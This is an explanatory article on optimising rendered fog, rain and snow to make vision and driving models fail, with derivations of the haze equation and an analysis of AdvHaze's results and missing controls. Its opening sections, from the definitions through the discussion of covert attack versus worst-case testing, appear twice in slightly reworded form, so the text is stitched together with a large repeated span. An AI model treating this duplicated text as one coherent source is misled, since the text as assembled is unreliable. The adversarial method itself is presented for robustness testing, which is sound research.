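# Differentiable weather renderers for adversarial testing of driving and vision systems

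## What it means to optimise weather against a vision model

A differentiable weather renderer is a program that draws fog, rain or snow into a camera image and can also compute how each pixel would change if the weather changed slightly, for example if the fog became denser or one snowflake moved. Researchers use these renderers to test image classifiers, object detectors, models that estimate motion between video frames, and models that steer a car from a camera image. An optimiser adjusts the weather step by step to increase the model's error.

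Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that existing image collections come overwhelmingly from clear weather, and that no labelled collection exists for, say, a known rainfall of 100 mm per hour. A renderer can fill this gap by adding weather to clear images that people have already labelled. Most work of this kind draws the weather at random and measures a model's average performance, whereas optimisation searches for the weather in which the model performs worst.

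### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. The best-known kind comes from an $L_p$ attack, which adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels and bounds its norm, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Within that limit every pixel can change freely, and the result is usually faint noise.

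Fog is anything but faint, so weather fits this picture badly. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, loosened the definition: the altered image may look quite different from the original, provided a person would still give the same answer for the task at hand. A driver turns the wheel by the same amount on a foggy bend as on a clear one. (If the fog hides the bend altogether the driver fails too, and the model's error is no longer adversarial in this sense.)

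Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, criticised pixel norms because free pixel changes don't correspond to anything that happens when a camera takes a picture. They instead optimised the lighting and the shape of rendered objects. Their images still looked natural when the largest pixel change reached about 0.82 of the full brightness range, a size at which pixel noise ruins a picture.

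Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's internals, especially its gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or works without any access to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes white-box assumptions as very strong, but says the main reason for making them is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. An attacker without access to the target can still optimise an adversarial example against another model and rely on transfer, meaning that the example also affects the target.

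### The optimisation problem

Let $I$ be a clear image, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model and $w$ the weather parameters. The renderer $R$ produces the weathered image $R(I, w)$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{w \in W} \; L\big(f(R(I, w)),\, y\big),$$

where $W$ is the set of weather the attacker allows.

The gradient-based attacks are mostly variations on this. In *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021), $w$ holds the brightness and density of haze at each pixel, and both must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), $w$ holds the bright specks from which rain streaks grow and the direction, length and brightness of the streaks, each with its own ceiling. An attacker who wants one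 particular wrong answer minimises the distance to that answer instead. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) does this by pushing a model's estimate towards zero motion at every pixel.

The set $W$ constrains the weather to be plausible. The simplest way to define it is to bound the parameters. Gao and colleagues found that bounds alone gave noisy pictures, because each pixel could take its own haze density, so they added a filter that forces neighbouring pixels to vary together. Schmalfuss and colleagues used a penalty that grows as snowflakes move away from where they started. The choice of parameters can also be enough to enforce plausibility. Liu and colleagues described lighting by a few smooth functions on a sphere, which excludes sharp, unnatural lighting. If $W$ is loose enough, a weather attack becomes in effect an Lp attack limited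 to fog-like colours, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could change.

To climb towards higher loss, the optimiser needs the gradient of $L$ with respect to $w$. Writing $I' = R(I, w)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I'} \, \frac{\partial I'}{\partial w}.$$

Backpropagation through the model gives $\partial L/\partial I'$, as in any white-box Lp attack, but the renderer must supply $\partial I'/\partial w$. Each step moves $w$ slightly along the gradient (or its sign) and keeps it inside $W$. Gao and colleagues take 10 steps, and Zhai and colleagues take 20. Attacks that alter textures, object shapes or lighting use the same chain rule. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 24 papers from this wider family of attacks in *RenderBender* and found only one aimed at motion estimation, and that attack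 used weather.

A recent fog attack on satellite image classifiers, FogFool, makes a simple example. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, blend a fog mask $C$ into the image:

$$I' = \lambda_b\big[(1-\lambda_w)\,C + \lambda_w\big] + (1-\lambda_b)\,I,$$

where $\lambda_b$ sets the strength of the fog and $\lambda_w$ its whiteness. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the derivative of a pixel with respect to the mask at that pixel is $\lambda_b(1-\lambda_w)$. With $\lambda_b = 0.5$ and $\lambda_w = 0.2$, say, raising the mask by 0.01 brightens the pixel by 0.004. If a brighter pixel there raises the loss, the optimiser thickens the fog at that spot, and otherwise it thins it.

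Falling particles are harder to optimise because an ordinary renderer treats each one as either in front of an object or behind it. Moving a snowflake back by a millimetre usually changes nothing, but when it passes behind a lamp post, the whole flake vanishes at once. The derivative is zero on both sides of that jump and undefined at it. Rounding causes a similar problem. If the renderer snaps each flake to the nearest whole pixel, a small shift doesn't change the image, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Soft occlusion edges fix the first problem, and interpolating between neighbouring pixels fixes the second.

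Random placement breaks the gradient in a different way. If the renderer scatters the flakes afresh on every call, the loss changes between calls for reasons unrelated to $w$. The 2022 snow attack fixes the flakes' random starting positions once, then optimises small offsets and the transparency of each flake. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced early fog and snow attacks on classifiers, reports that making snow fast and differentiable was "non-trivial" and depended on drawing flake intensities from an exponential distribution.

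Gradient ascent can prove that $W$ contains harmful weather by finding an example. Even with good derivatives, though, it doesn't necessarily find the worst case, so $W$ may still contain harmful weather when an attack fails.

### How a camera records weather

Fog consists of droplets far too small to see individually. They scatter away part of the light from each object and scatter other light into the camera, so contrast falls with distance. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), later extended by Tremblay and colleagues, treats fog as steady weather whose effect depends entirely on distance. The natural measure of fog severity is visibility in metres. The driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026), for example, contains each scene rendered without fog and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, using the standard light-scattering law.

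Raindrops are typically 1 to 2 mm across and fall fast enough to blur into streaks while the shutter is open. Most are too small in the image to show as streaks and instead blend into a veil much like fog. For the camera of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, Tremblay and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more at 50 mm of rain per hour, and 0.7% at 5 mm. A visible drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, gathering light from a field of about 165 degrees, so its colour depends on the surroundings as well as on what lies behind it. The camera's focus blurs it further. Real rain also brings wet surfaces, reflections and cloud, which Tremblay and colleagues say their purely physical renderer ignores.

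Snow falls more slowly than rain, so flakes appear as blobs or short smears. A near flake is large and out of focus, and it crosses many pixels between two frames, while a distant one is a dot that hardly moves. Flakes also pass behind objects.

Water or snow stuck to the lens stays at the same place in the image while the scene moves past. It is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch. The fakeWeather attacks imitate water or snow on the lens.

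### Three meanings of "physically plausible"

Papers in this field often call their weather physically plausible or realistic, and the words cover at least three different properties.

*Plausible appearance* means that an image looks like weather to a person. Zhuang and colleagues call FogFool physically plausible on this basis, because its fog starts as Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that graphics programmers use for clouds and smoke. The blending formula does not include distance. This matters little in a satellite image, where the ground is at nearly the same distance everywhere, but in a street scene it would put as much fog over the nearest car as over the farthest building.

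*Plausible geometry and motion* means that the weather is positioned and moves as it would in the real scene. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) set out what this requires in video. Snowflakes should disappear behind objects and appear to fall farther when they are close to the camera. A fog cloud between two objects should stay there when the camera turns. An attack on a single image can be checked for correct distances but not for motion, because there is no second frame.

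*Plausible occurrence* means that such weather is likely enough to matter. This is the hardest property to establish, and neither of the others implies it. Bounds on each parameter don't guarantee it, since a combination of individually ordinary values can be very rare. The relevant measure is the share of natural snowfalls that would cause an error of similar size. The probability of the exact optimised scatter doesn't help, because any particular arrangement of 3,000 snowflakes, optimised or random, would never fall in exactly that way again. If the share is one in a hundred, a car will meet such snow on its first winter drive, but if it is one in a trillion, the attack reveals something about the model and very little about real winter conditions. The attack success rate, which is the share of tested images that the model gets wrong under attack, can be the same in both cases.

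### Covert attack or worst-case test

One reason researchers give for optimising weather is that an attacker might do it. Zhuang and colleagues present FogFool as a "practical, stealthy" threat to satellite image classification, and Zhai and colleagues describe rain as "natural camouflage" for an attack, since added noise might arouse suspicion. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that anyone who studies an attack in a security context should supply at least one realistic example that motivates it.

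Optimised weather is hard to defend as a realistic attack, because nobody can arrange falling snow. An attacker who can edit the image file could add optimised fog but has easier options, and NIST's account of a commercial detector of phishing web pages suggests that real attackers use those. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. Zhai and colleagues tried to reproduce their rain physically, using a watering can for the drops and an electric fan to slant them, and they show an object detector failing on the result. They acknowledge that natural rain cannot be controlled, and say that they aimed to simulate rain that defeats a model.

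The other reason to optimise weather against a vision model is to test the worst case. Schmalfuss and colleagues give this reason in their 2023 paper, where they call manipulating real weather "clearly impossible" and say the attack is meant to assess models under the worst weather they might meet. This seems to me the sounder case for this line of work, but it changes what a study has to show.

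## What it means to optimise weather against a vision model

A differentiable weather renderer is a program that draws fog, rain or snow into a camera image and can also compute how each pixel would change if a property of the weather, such as the density of the fog or the position of one snowflake, changed slightly. Researchers use these renderers to test image classifiers, object detectors, models that estimate motion between video frames, and models that steer a car from a camera image. An optimiser adjusts the weather step by step to increase the model's error.

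Rendering makes up for a shortage of labelled bad-weather images by adding weather to clear images that people have already labelled. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) points out that existing image collections come overwhelmingly from clear weather, and that no labelled collection exists for, say, a known rainfall of 100 mm per hour. Most tests that use rendered weather draw it at random and measure a model's average performance, whereas optimisation searches for the weather that makes the model perform worst.

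### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong while people still interpret it correctly. The best-known kind comes from an Lp attack, which adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels and limits its size with a norm, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, for instance, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Within that limit each pixel can change independently, and the result is usually faint noise.

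Fog is anything but faint, so weather fits this picture badly. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, loosened the definition: the altered image may look quite different from the original, provided a person would still give the same answer for the task at hand. A driver turns the wheel by the same amount on a foggy bend as on a clear one. (If the fog hides the bend altogether the driver fails too, and the model's error is no longer adversarial in this sense.)

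Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, criticised pixel norms on more basic grounds, because changing pixels freely doesn't correspond to anything that happens when a camera takes a picture. They optimised the lighting and shape of rendered objects instead. Their images still looked natural when the largest pixel change reached about 82% of the full brightness range, though pixel noise that large ruins a picture.

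Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's internals, especially its gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or not even those. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes white-box assumptions as very strong, but gives the main reason for making them, which is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. An attacker without access can still optimise an adversarial example against another model and rely on its effect carrying over to the target, which is called transfer.

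### The optimisation problem

Let $I$ be a clear image, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model and $w$ the weather parameters. The renderer $R$ produces the weathered image $R(I, w)$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{w \in W} \; L\big(f(R(I, w)),\, y\big),$$

where $W$ is the set of weather the attacker allows.

Most of the gradient-based attacks are variations on this. In *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021), $w$ holds the brightness and the density of haze at each pixel, and both must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), $w$ holds the bright specks from which rain streaks are grown, the direction and length of the streaks, and their brightness, each with its own upper limit. An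 attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the distance to that answer instead. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) does this by pushing a model's motion estimate towards zero at every pixel.

The set $W$ defines which weather parameters count as plausible, and the simplest way to build it is with bounds. Gao and colleagues found that bounds alone usually gave noisy pictures, because each pixel could take its own haze density, so they added a filter that makes neighbouring pixels vary together. Schmalfuss and colleagues used a penalty that grows as snowflakes move away from their starting positions. The choice of parameters can also be enough on its own, as when Liu and colleagues described lighting by a few smooth functions on a sphere, which filters out sharp, unnatural lighting. If $W$ is loose enough, a weather attack becomes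 an Lp attack restricted to fog-like colours, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could change.

To climb towards higher loss, the optimiser needs the gradient of $L$ with respect to $w$. Writing $I' = R(I, w)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I'} \, \frac{\partial I'}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial I'$ comes from backpropagation through the model, as in any white-box Lp attack, while $\partial I'/\partial w$ has to come from the renderer. Each step moves $w$ a little along the gradient (or along its sign) and keeps $w$ inside $W$. Gao and colleagues take 10 steps, and Zhai and colleagues take 20. Attacks that alter textures, object shapes or lighting use the same chain rule. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 24 attack papers from this wider family and found only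 one aimed at motion estimation, which used weather.

A recent fog attack on satellite image classifiers, FogFool, makes a simple example. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, blend a fog mask $C$ into the image:

$$I' = \lambda_b\big[(1-\lambda_w)\,C + \lambda_w\big] + (1-\lambda_b)\,I,$$

where $\lambda_b$ sets the strength of the fog and $\lambda_w$ its whiteness. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the derivative of a pixel with respect to the mask at that pixel is $\lambda_b(1-\lambda_w)$. With $\lambda_b = 0.5$ and $\lambda_w = 0.2$, say, raising the mask by 0.01 brightens the pixel by 0.004. If a brighter pixel there raises the loss, the optimiser raises the mask at that spot, and otherwise it lowers it.

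Falling particles are harder. In an ordinary renderer, a snowflake near a lamp post is either in front of the post or behind it. Moving the flake back by a millimetre usually changes nothing, but at one particular depth the whole flake vanishes. The derivative is zero on both sides of that jump and undefined at it. Rounding causes a similar problem. If the renderer snaps each flake to the nearest whole pixel, a small shift leaves the image unchanged and the optimiser has no slope to follow. Soft occlusion edges fix the first problem, and interpolating between neighbouring pixels fixes the second.

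Random placement also breaks the gradient. If the renderer scatters the flakes afresh on every call, the loss changes for reasons unrelated to $w$. Schmalfuss and colleagues scatter the flakes once, freeze their starting positions, and then optimise small offsets and the transparency of each flake. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents early fog and snow attacks on classifiers. It reports that making snow fast and differentiable was "non-trivial" and depended on an exponential distribution for the flakes' intensities.

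Even with good derivatives, gradient ascent may not find the most harmful weather in $W$, so a failed attack doesn't prove that all the weather in $W$ is harmless.

### How a camera records weather

Fog droplets are far too small to be seen individually. They scatter away part of the light from each object and scatter other light into the camera, so contrast falls with distance. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), which Tremblay and colleagues later extended, treats fog as steady weather whose whole effect depends on distance. Fog's severity is naturally measured by visibility in metres. The driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026), for example, offers every scene in clear conditions and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

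Raindrops are typically 1 to 2 mm across and fall fast enough to blur into streaks while the shutter is open, but most are too small in the image to show up individually. For the camera of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, Tremblay and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more at 50 mm of rain per hour, and 0.7% at 5 mm per hour. The rest blend into a veil much like fog. A visible drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of about 165 degrees, so its colour depends on the surroundings as well as on what lies behind it. It may also be out of focus. Real rain also brings wet surfaces, reflections and cloud, which Tremblay and colleagues' purely physical renderer leaves out.

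Snow falls more slowly than rain, so flakes appear as blobs or short smears. A near flake is large, often out of focus, and moves many pixels between frames, while a distant one is a dot that hardly moves. Flakes also pass behind objects.

Water or snow stuck to the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. It is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch. The fakeWeather attacks imitate this effect.

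### Three meanings of "physically plausible"

Authors in this field often call their weather physically plausible or realistic, and the words cover at least three different properties.

*Plausible appearance* means that the picture looks like weather to a person. Zhuang and colleagues call FogFool physically plausible because its fog starts as Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that graphics programmers use for clouds and smoke. The blending formula has no distance term. This matters little in a satellite image, where the ground is at nearly the same distance everywhere, but on a street it would put equal fog on the nearest bumper and the farthest building.

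*Plausible geometry and motion* means that the weather fits the scene's depth and the camera's movement. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) sets out the requirements for video. Snowflakes should disappear behind objects and appear to fall farther between frames when they are close to the camera. A fog cloud between two objects should stay there when the camera turns. An attack on a single image can still get distances wrong, but it has no motion to check.

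*Plausible occurrence* means that such weather is likely enough to matter. This is the hardest property to establish, and neither of the other two implies it. Bounding each parameter isn't enough, since a combination of individually ordinary values can be very rare. Any exact arrangement of 3,000 snowflakes, optimised or random, would never fall naturally, so plausibility depends on the share of natural snowfalls that would cause an error of similar size. If that share is one in a hundred, a car will meet such snow early in its first winter. If it is one in a trillion, the attack reveals something about the model but very little about the errors to expect in winter. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the same in both cases because it is only the share of tested images that the model gets wrong under attack.

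### Covert attack or worst-case test

Authors give two reasons for optimising weather, and the first is that an attacker might do it. Zhuang and colleagues present FogFool as a "practical, stealthy" threat to satellite image classification, and Zhai and colleagues describe rain as "natural camouflage" for an attack, because added noise might look suspicious. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets a modest standard for such claims by saying that anyone who studies an attack in a security context should give at least one motivating example, preferably from the real world.

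It is hard to find a realistic example of an attacker who would use optimised weather. Nobody can arrange falling snow, and someone who can edit the image file has easier options than pasting in optimised fog. Real attackers seem to take the easier options, judging by NIST's account of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. Zhai and colleagues did try to reproduce their simulated rain physically, using a watering can for the drops and an electric fan for the slant, and they show an object detector failing on the result. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can control natural rain, and reply that they only meant to show how to simulate rain that defeats a model.

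That reply already belongs to the other purpose, the worst-case test. Schmalfuss and colleagues adopt this purpose explicitly in the 2023 paper, where they call manipulating real weather "clearly impossible" and present their attack as a way to assess models under worst-case conditions. This justification is sounder, but it changes what a study has to show. A covert attack needs to look plausible, and usually needs to transfer between models as well, because an attacker rarely has access to the target model's gradients. A tester does have access, so relying on a white-box attack is not a weakness. The tester needs plausible geometry and some argument that such weather occurs, since engineers have little reason to prepare for weather that doesn't.

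Both purposes need the same control. Even unoptimised rain and fog cause errors in vision models, so errors under optimised rain may not be due to the optimisation. Researchers can separate the two effects by also running the model on random weather, drawn by the same renderer in the same amount, and crediting the optimiser only with the difference. Zhai and colleagues matched ordinary and optimised rain by the area that the streaks cover. At the heavier of their two settings, the classifier Inception v3 misclassified 45.5% of images under ordinary rain and 98.6% under optimised rain. For Inception v4, which was not used in the optimisation, the rates were 43.2% and 54.3%. Ordinary rain therefore accounts for most of the 54.3%, which would look like a strong transferred attack without the control.

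The match is not perfect, because the ordinary rain came from an existing streak database and not from their own generator, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between the two. "Equal amount" is also ambiguous, because two snowfalls can have the same number of flakes but differ in brightness. Kang and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since in their examples the optimised snow is lighter than the random snow and still does more damage. The number of tries matters too. Zhai and colleagues keep the most damaging image from 20 optimisation steps, so a strict control would keep the most damaging of 20 random draws.

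## Fog and haze optimised through the light-scattering equation

Fog is the easiest weather to optimise because a short, easily differentiated equation gives its effect on each pixel. AdvHaze applies this equation with an estimated depth map and optimises the haze. Two other attacks on image classifiers overlay a foggy texture on the image without accounting for depth.

### The equation and its gradients

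Let $I$ be the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. In haze the camera records

$$H = I\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, so $I\,t$ is what remains of the object's own brightness. The atmospheric light $A$ is the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it, and $A(1-t)$ is the light that the fog scatters into the camera. Each thin layer of fog removes a fixed fraction of the light that enters it, so the light decays exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the scattering coefficient $\beta$.

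This is Koschmieder's law, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes as the standard optical model behind physics-based fog simulation. If $d$ is in metres, $\beta$ determines the visibility, conventionally defined as the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains. This distance is about $3/\beta$, so a coefficient of 0.03 per metre gives a visibility of 100 m.

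The optimiser needs the derivatives of $H$ with respect to $\beta$ and $A$. Density affects the pixel only through $t$, and $\partial H/\partial t = I - A$ while $\partial t/\partial\beta = -d\,t$. Multiplying the two gives the first derivative below, and the second comes straight from the equation:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta} = d\,t\,(A - I), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial A} = 1 - t.$$

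Thicker fog therefore brightens pixels darker than $A$ and dims brighter ones. Fog density has no effect on a pixel that already equals $A$.

A dark pixel with $I = 0.2$ at distance $d = 10$, in haze with $A = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, has $t = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $H \approx 0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.9 \times 0.63 \approx 0.64$. The derivative of $H$ with respect to the density $\beta$ is $10 \times 0.37 \times 0.7 \approx 2.6$, so raising $\beta$ by 0.01 brightens the pixel by about 0.026, or between six and seven grey levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Raising $A$ by 0.01 brightens it by only about 0.006.

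Sensitivity to density depends on distance through the factor $d\,e^{-\beta d}$, which peaks at $d = 1/\beta$, where its derivative $(1-\beta d)\,e^{-\beta d}$ is zero. The example pixel is at this distance. At distance 1, the same pixel would have a sensitivity of about 0.63, because there is hardly any fog in front of it, and at distance 50 about 0.24, because it has already faded into the fog. The peak lies at about a third of the visibility. Sensitivity to $A$ keeps rising with distance. An attacker can therefore alter the background through $A$ and the middle distance through $\beta$, but can do very little to the nearest objects.

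Whether $\beta$ and $A$ are the same everywhere matters even more. If they are, two points at equal distance with clear brightnesses $I_1$ and $I_2$ differ in the haze by $t\,(I_1 - I_2)$, so uniform haze can only reduce the contrast between them. Uneven haze can create a pattern on a plain surface. Suppose a wall with uniform brightness $I = 0.2$ stands at distance 10, and $\beta$ is 0.09 in front of one patch and 0.11 in front of the next. The patches come out at 0.62 and 0.67, about 13 grey levels apart.

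### AdvHaze with uniform and uneven haze

Gao and colleagues built AdvHaze on this equation. They rejected generative networks that turn clear images into hazy ones because such networks give an attacker no way to fine-tune the haze. Their depth map comes from MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single photograph. The haze starts at $A = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the optimiser takes ten steps. At each step it adds the new gradient to a running total (the momentum factor is 1, so earlier gradients do not decay) and moves every parameter by 0.01 in the direction of the total's sign. All three colour channels share the same $A$, which keeps the haze grey.

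The attack has two variants. The first uses one $A$ and one $\beta$ for the whole image. The second gives each pixel its own $A$ and $\beta$, then blurs both maps with a Gaussian filter before rendering. The optimiser adjusts the unblurred maps, and the gradient passes back through the blur.

Gao and colleagues attacked four classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and on NIPS 2017, a set of 1,000 images from a competition on adversarial examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the transfer columns showing the range over the three classifiers that the optimiser did not use.

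| Optimised against | ImageNet: uniform | ImageNet: uneven | ImageNet: uneven, transfer | NIPS 2017: uniform | NIPS 2017: uneven | NIPS 2017: uneven, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.88 | 99.22 | 42–45 | 6.28 | 99.86 | 56–61 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.37 | 99.48 | 43–46 | 11.84 | 99.57 | 57–59 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.15 | 96.40 | 20–27 | 15.26 | 99.43 | 29–40 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 9.07 | 99.95 | 33–42 | 17.40 | 99.86 | 46–58 |

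These rates must exclude images that a classifier already got wrong, although the stated definition is the number of misclassified images divided by the total number of images. DenseNet-161 misclassifies more than a fifth of the clean ImageNet validation set, so a rate of 2.88% would otherwise be impossible.

Both variants use the same equation, depth estimates, starting haze and number of steps. The optimiser adjusts two numbers in the uniform variant and two per pixel in the uneven one, or about 100,000 for a 224 by 224 image, before the blur links neighbouring values. So the uneven variant succeeds because it can vary the haze across the picture, and fog itself contributes little. Uniform haze can't add new patterns to a surface. Its gradient is also a sum over the whole image, in which pixels where thicker haze would help the attack cancel pixels where thinner haze would.

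The transfer results for uniform haze support this reading. A uniform haze optimised against another classifier affects the target much like ordinary haze, yet it causes most of the few failures seen when the haze is optimised against the target itself. On ImageNet, DenseNet-161 fails on 2.0% to 2.4% of images under hazes optimised against the other three models, and on 2.9% under the haze optimised against itself. For MobileNet-v2, the figures are 6.1% to 7.4% and 9.1%.

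The rates for uniform haze are only a lower bound on the harm it can do, because ten sign steps try only ten pairs of values. Gradients are unnecessary with two parameters, because a grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the full range those steps could reach has only 441 pairs, and all of them can be tried.

### The missing control

Gao and colleagues compared AdvHaze with four pixel-noise attacks and one attack that recolours the image. They did not run the random-weather control, which here would use smooth maps of $A$ and $\beta$ drawn at random with the same blur and range as AdvHaze's.

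Patchiness alone probably explains little of the white-box results, since random patches would have to fool a classifier almost every time to produce a 99% success rate. In transfer attacks, however, if a patchy haze fools an unfamiliar classifier on 40% of images, patchiness alone may explain much of that rate.

The comparison with pixel noise has a different problem, which is that haze achieves similar transfer but can apparently change each pixel much more. Averaged over all twelve pairs of models, uneven haze transfers to 37% of ImageNet images, against 44% for MI-FGSM, a noise attack that uses the same momentum steps. On NIPS 2017 the averages are 51% for haze and 49% for noise. The noise attacks could change a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.04. For haze, ten steps of 0.01 can move $\beta$ anywhere between 0 and 0.2 and $A$ anywhere between 0.8 and 1, unless the bounds are tighter,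 and Gao and colleagues don't state them. Those ranges would let the example pixel end up anywhere from 0.2, its clear value, to 0.89.

Haze, though, causes errors on some images that pixel noise does not, so a tester who used only noise would miss those errors. Gao and colleagues compared the sets of images on which each attack succeeded and found less overlap between haze and noise than among the noise attacks, especially for examples optimised against Inception-v3.

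### How natural the uneven haze is

Real haze is uneven too, so a separate $\beta$ at each pixel isn't unphysical in itself. If the density varies along a line of sight, the transmission is

$$t = \exp\!\Big(-\!\int_0^d \beta(s)\,ds\Big) = e^{-\bar\beta d},$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average density along the line. Any map of positive $\beta$ values therefore matches some arrangement of haze in the air, at least for a single picture. (The attacks on motion estimation build their fog from particles in 3D instead.)

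The map can vary too sharply to be plausible. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view across 224 pixels, neighbouring lines of sight are only about 5 cm apart at a distance of 10 m. A pattern that changes every few pixels would need wisps a few tens of centimetres wide, each keeping a different average density all the way from the camera to the object, whereas one that changes over 50 pixels would need only ordinary drifting patches. The width of the Gaussian filter determines which pattern the attack produces, but Gao and colleagues don't report that width.

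FoHIS, an older simulator described in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, is a better source of uneven haze. It varies the coefficient with smooth 3D noise and with height above the ground. Random draws from it would make a good control, and an attack that optimised its settings would stay closer to physically plausible haze.

### Whether β means anything in metres

The depth map is a further difficulty because MiDaS estimates only relative inverse depth. Its output is larger for nearer objects, but true inverse depth equals this output times an unknown scale plus an unknown offset, so a single photograph passed through MiDaS doesn't give depth in metres. A stereo pair also measures inverse depth, and it does give depth in metres if the distance $B$ between the cameras and the focal length $f$ are known. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass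 Fog Density Modeling* (2026) gives the formula $Z = Bf/\text{disparity}$, where $Z$ is depth.

The renderer uses only the product $\beta d$, so doubling every depth has the same effect as doubling the density. If depths were in metres, the starting value $\beta = 0.1$ would mean a visibility of about 30 m, which is very thick fog. If the software instead rescaled every depth map to run from 0 to 10, the farthest object would keep 37% of its light whether it was a mountain range or a nearby wall. The unknown offset adds a different error because it changes the ratio between near and far distances. Visibility falls with distance in Gao and colleagues' sample images, so they must have converted inverse depth somehow, but they don't say how.

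AdvHaze's $\beta$ therefore sets how strong the haze looks, and readers cannot convert its values into visibility. Real fog would also have little effect on many of these photographs. At a visibility of 100 m, 94% of the light from a dog 2 m away still reaches the camera. An attack that used physical distances would have almost no effect on a close-up, even if it could vary the haze freely.

Newer depth models offer a practical remedy for this problem because they estimate distance in metres from a single image. The fog pipeline in *A Data Efficiency Study* uses such a model to make the whole scene more consistent. With metric depth, a tester could limit the attack to a visibility range, such as 50 to 200 m, and compare the result with weather records.

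Gao and colleagues measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score that needs no reference image and is lower for better quality. On ImageNet, uneven haze scored about 5.7 and uniform haze about 5.0. Among the noise attacks, MI-FGSM scored between 7.2 and 10.3, and FGSM, which takes a single large step, between 16 and 35, but two others scored about as well as haze or better. One of these, TI-MI-FGSM, scored about 5.0 even though Gao and colleagues found its blotches easy to see, and they caution that NIQE doesn't reflect quality perfectly. It measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, so it doesn't measure whether a grey patch looks like haze or could occur as haze.

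### Fractal fog without depth

The Fog attack that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2019 does not use distance. It generates a foggy texture with the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics. The algorithm starts with a value at each corner of a square. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset, then sets the middle of each side to the average of its neighbours plus another random offset. It repeats this on progressively smaller squares, with smaller offsets each time, until every pixel has a value. The resulting texture has large soft banks with finer wisps inside them.

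In the attack, an optimiser sets the offsets that the ordinary algorithm draws at random. The offsets are well suited to this because every value in the texture is a weighted sum of them, so the derivatives are constants. An early offset changes a large area of fog, and a late one changes a single pixel. There are about as many offsets as pixels, so the algorithm could produce any pattern if the offsets could be any size. The texture keeps looking like fog only because the late, fine-scale offsets must be small.

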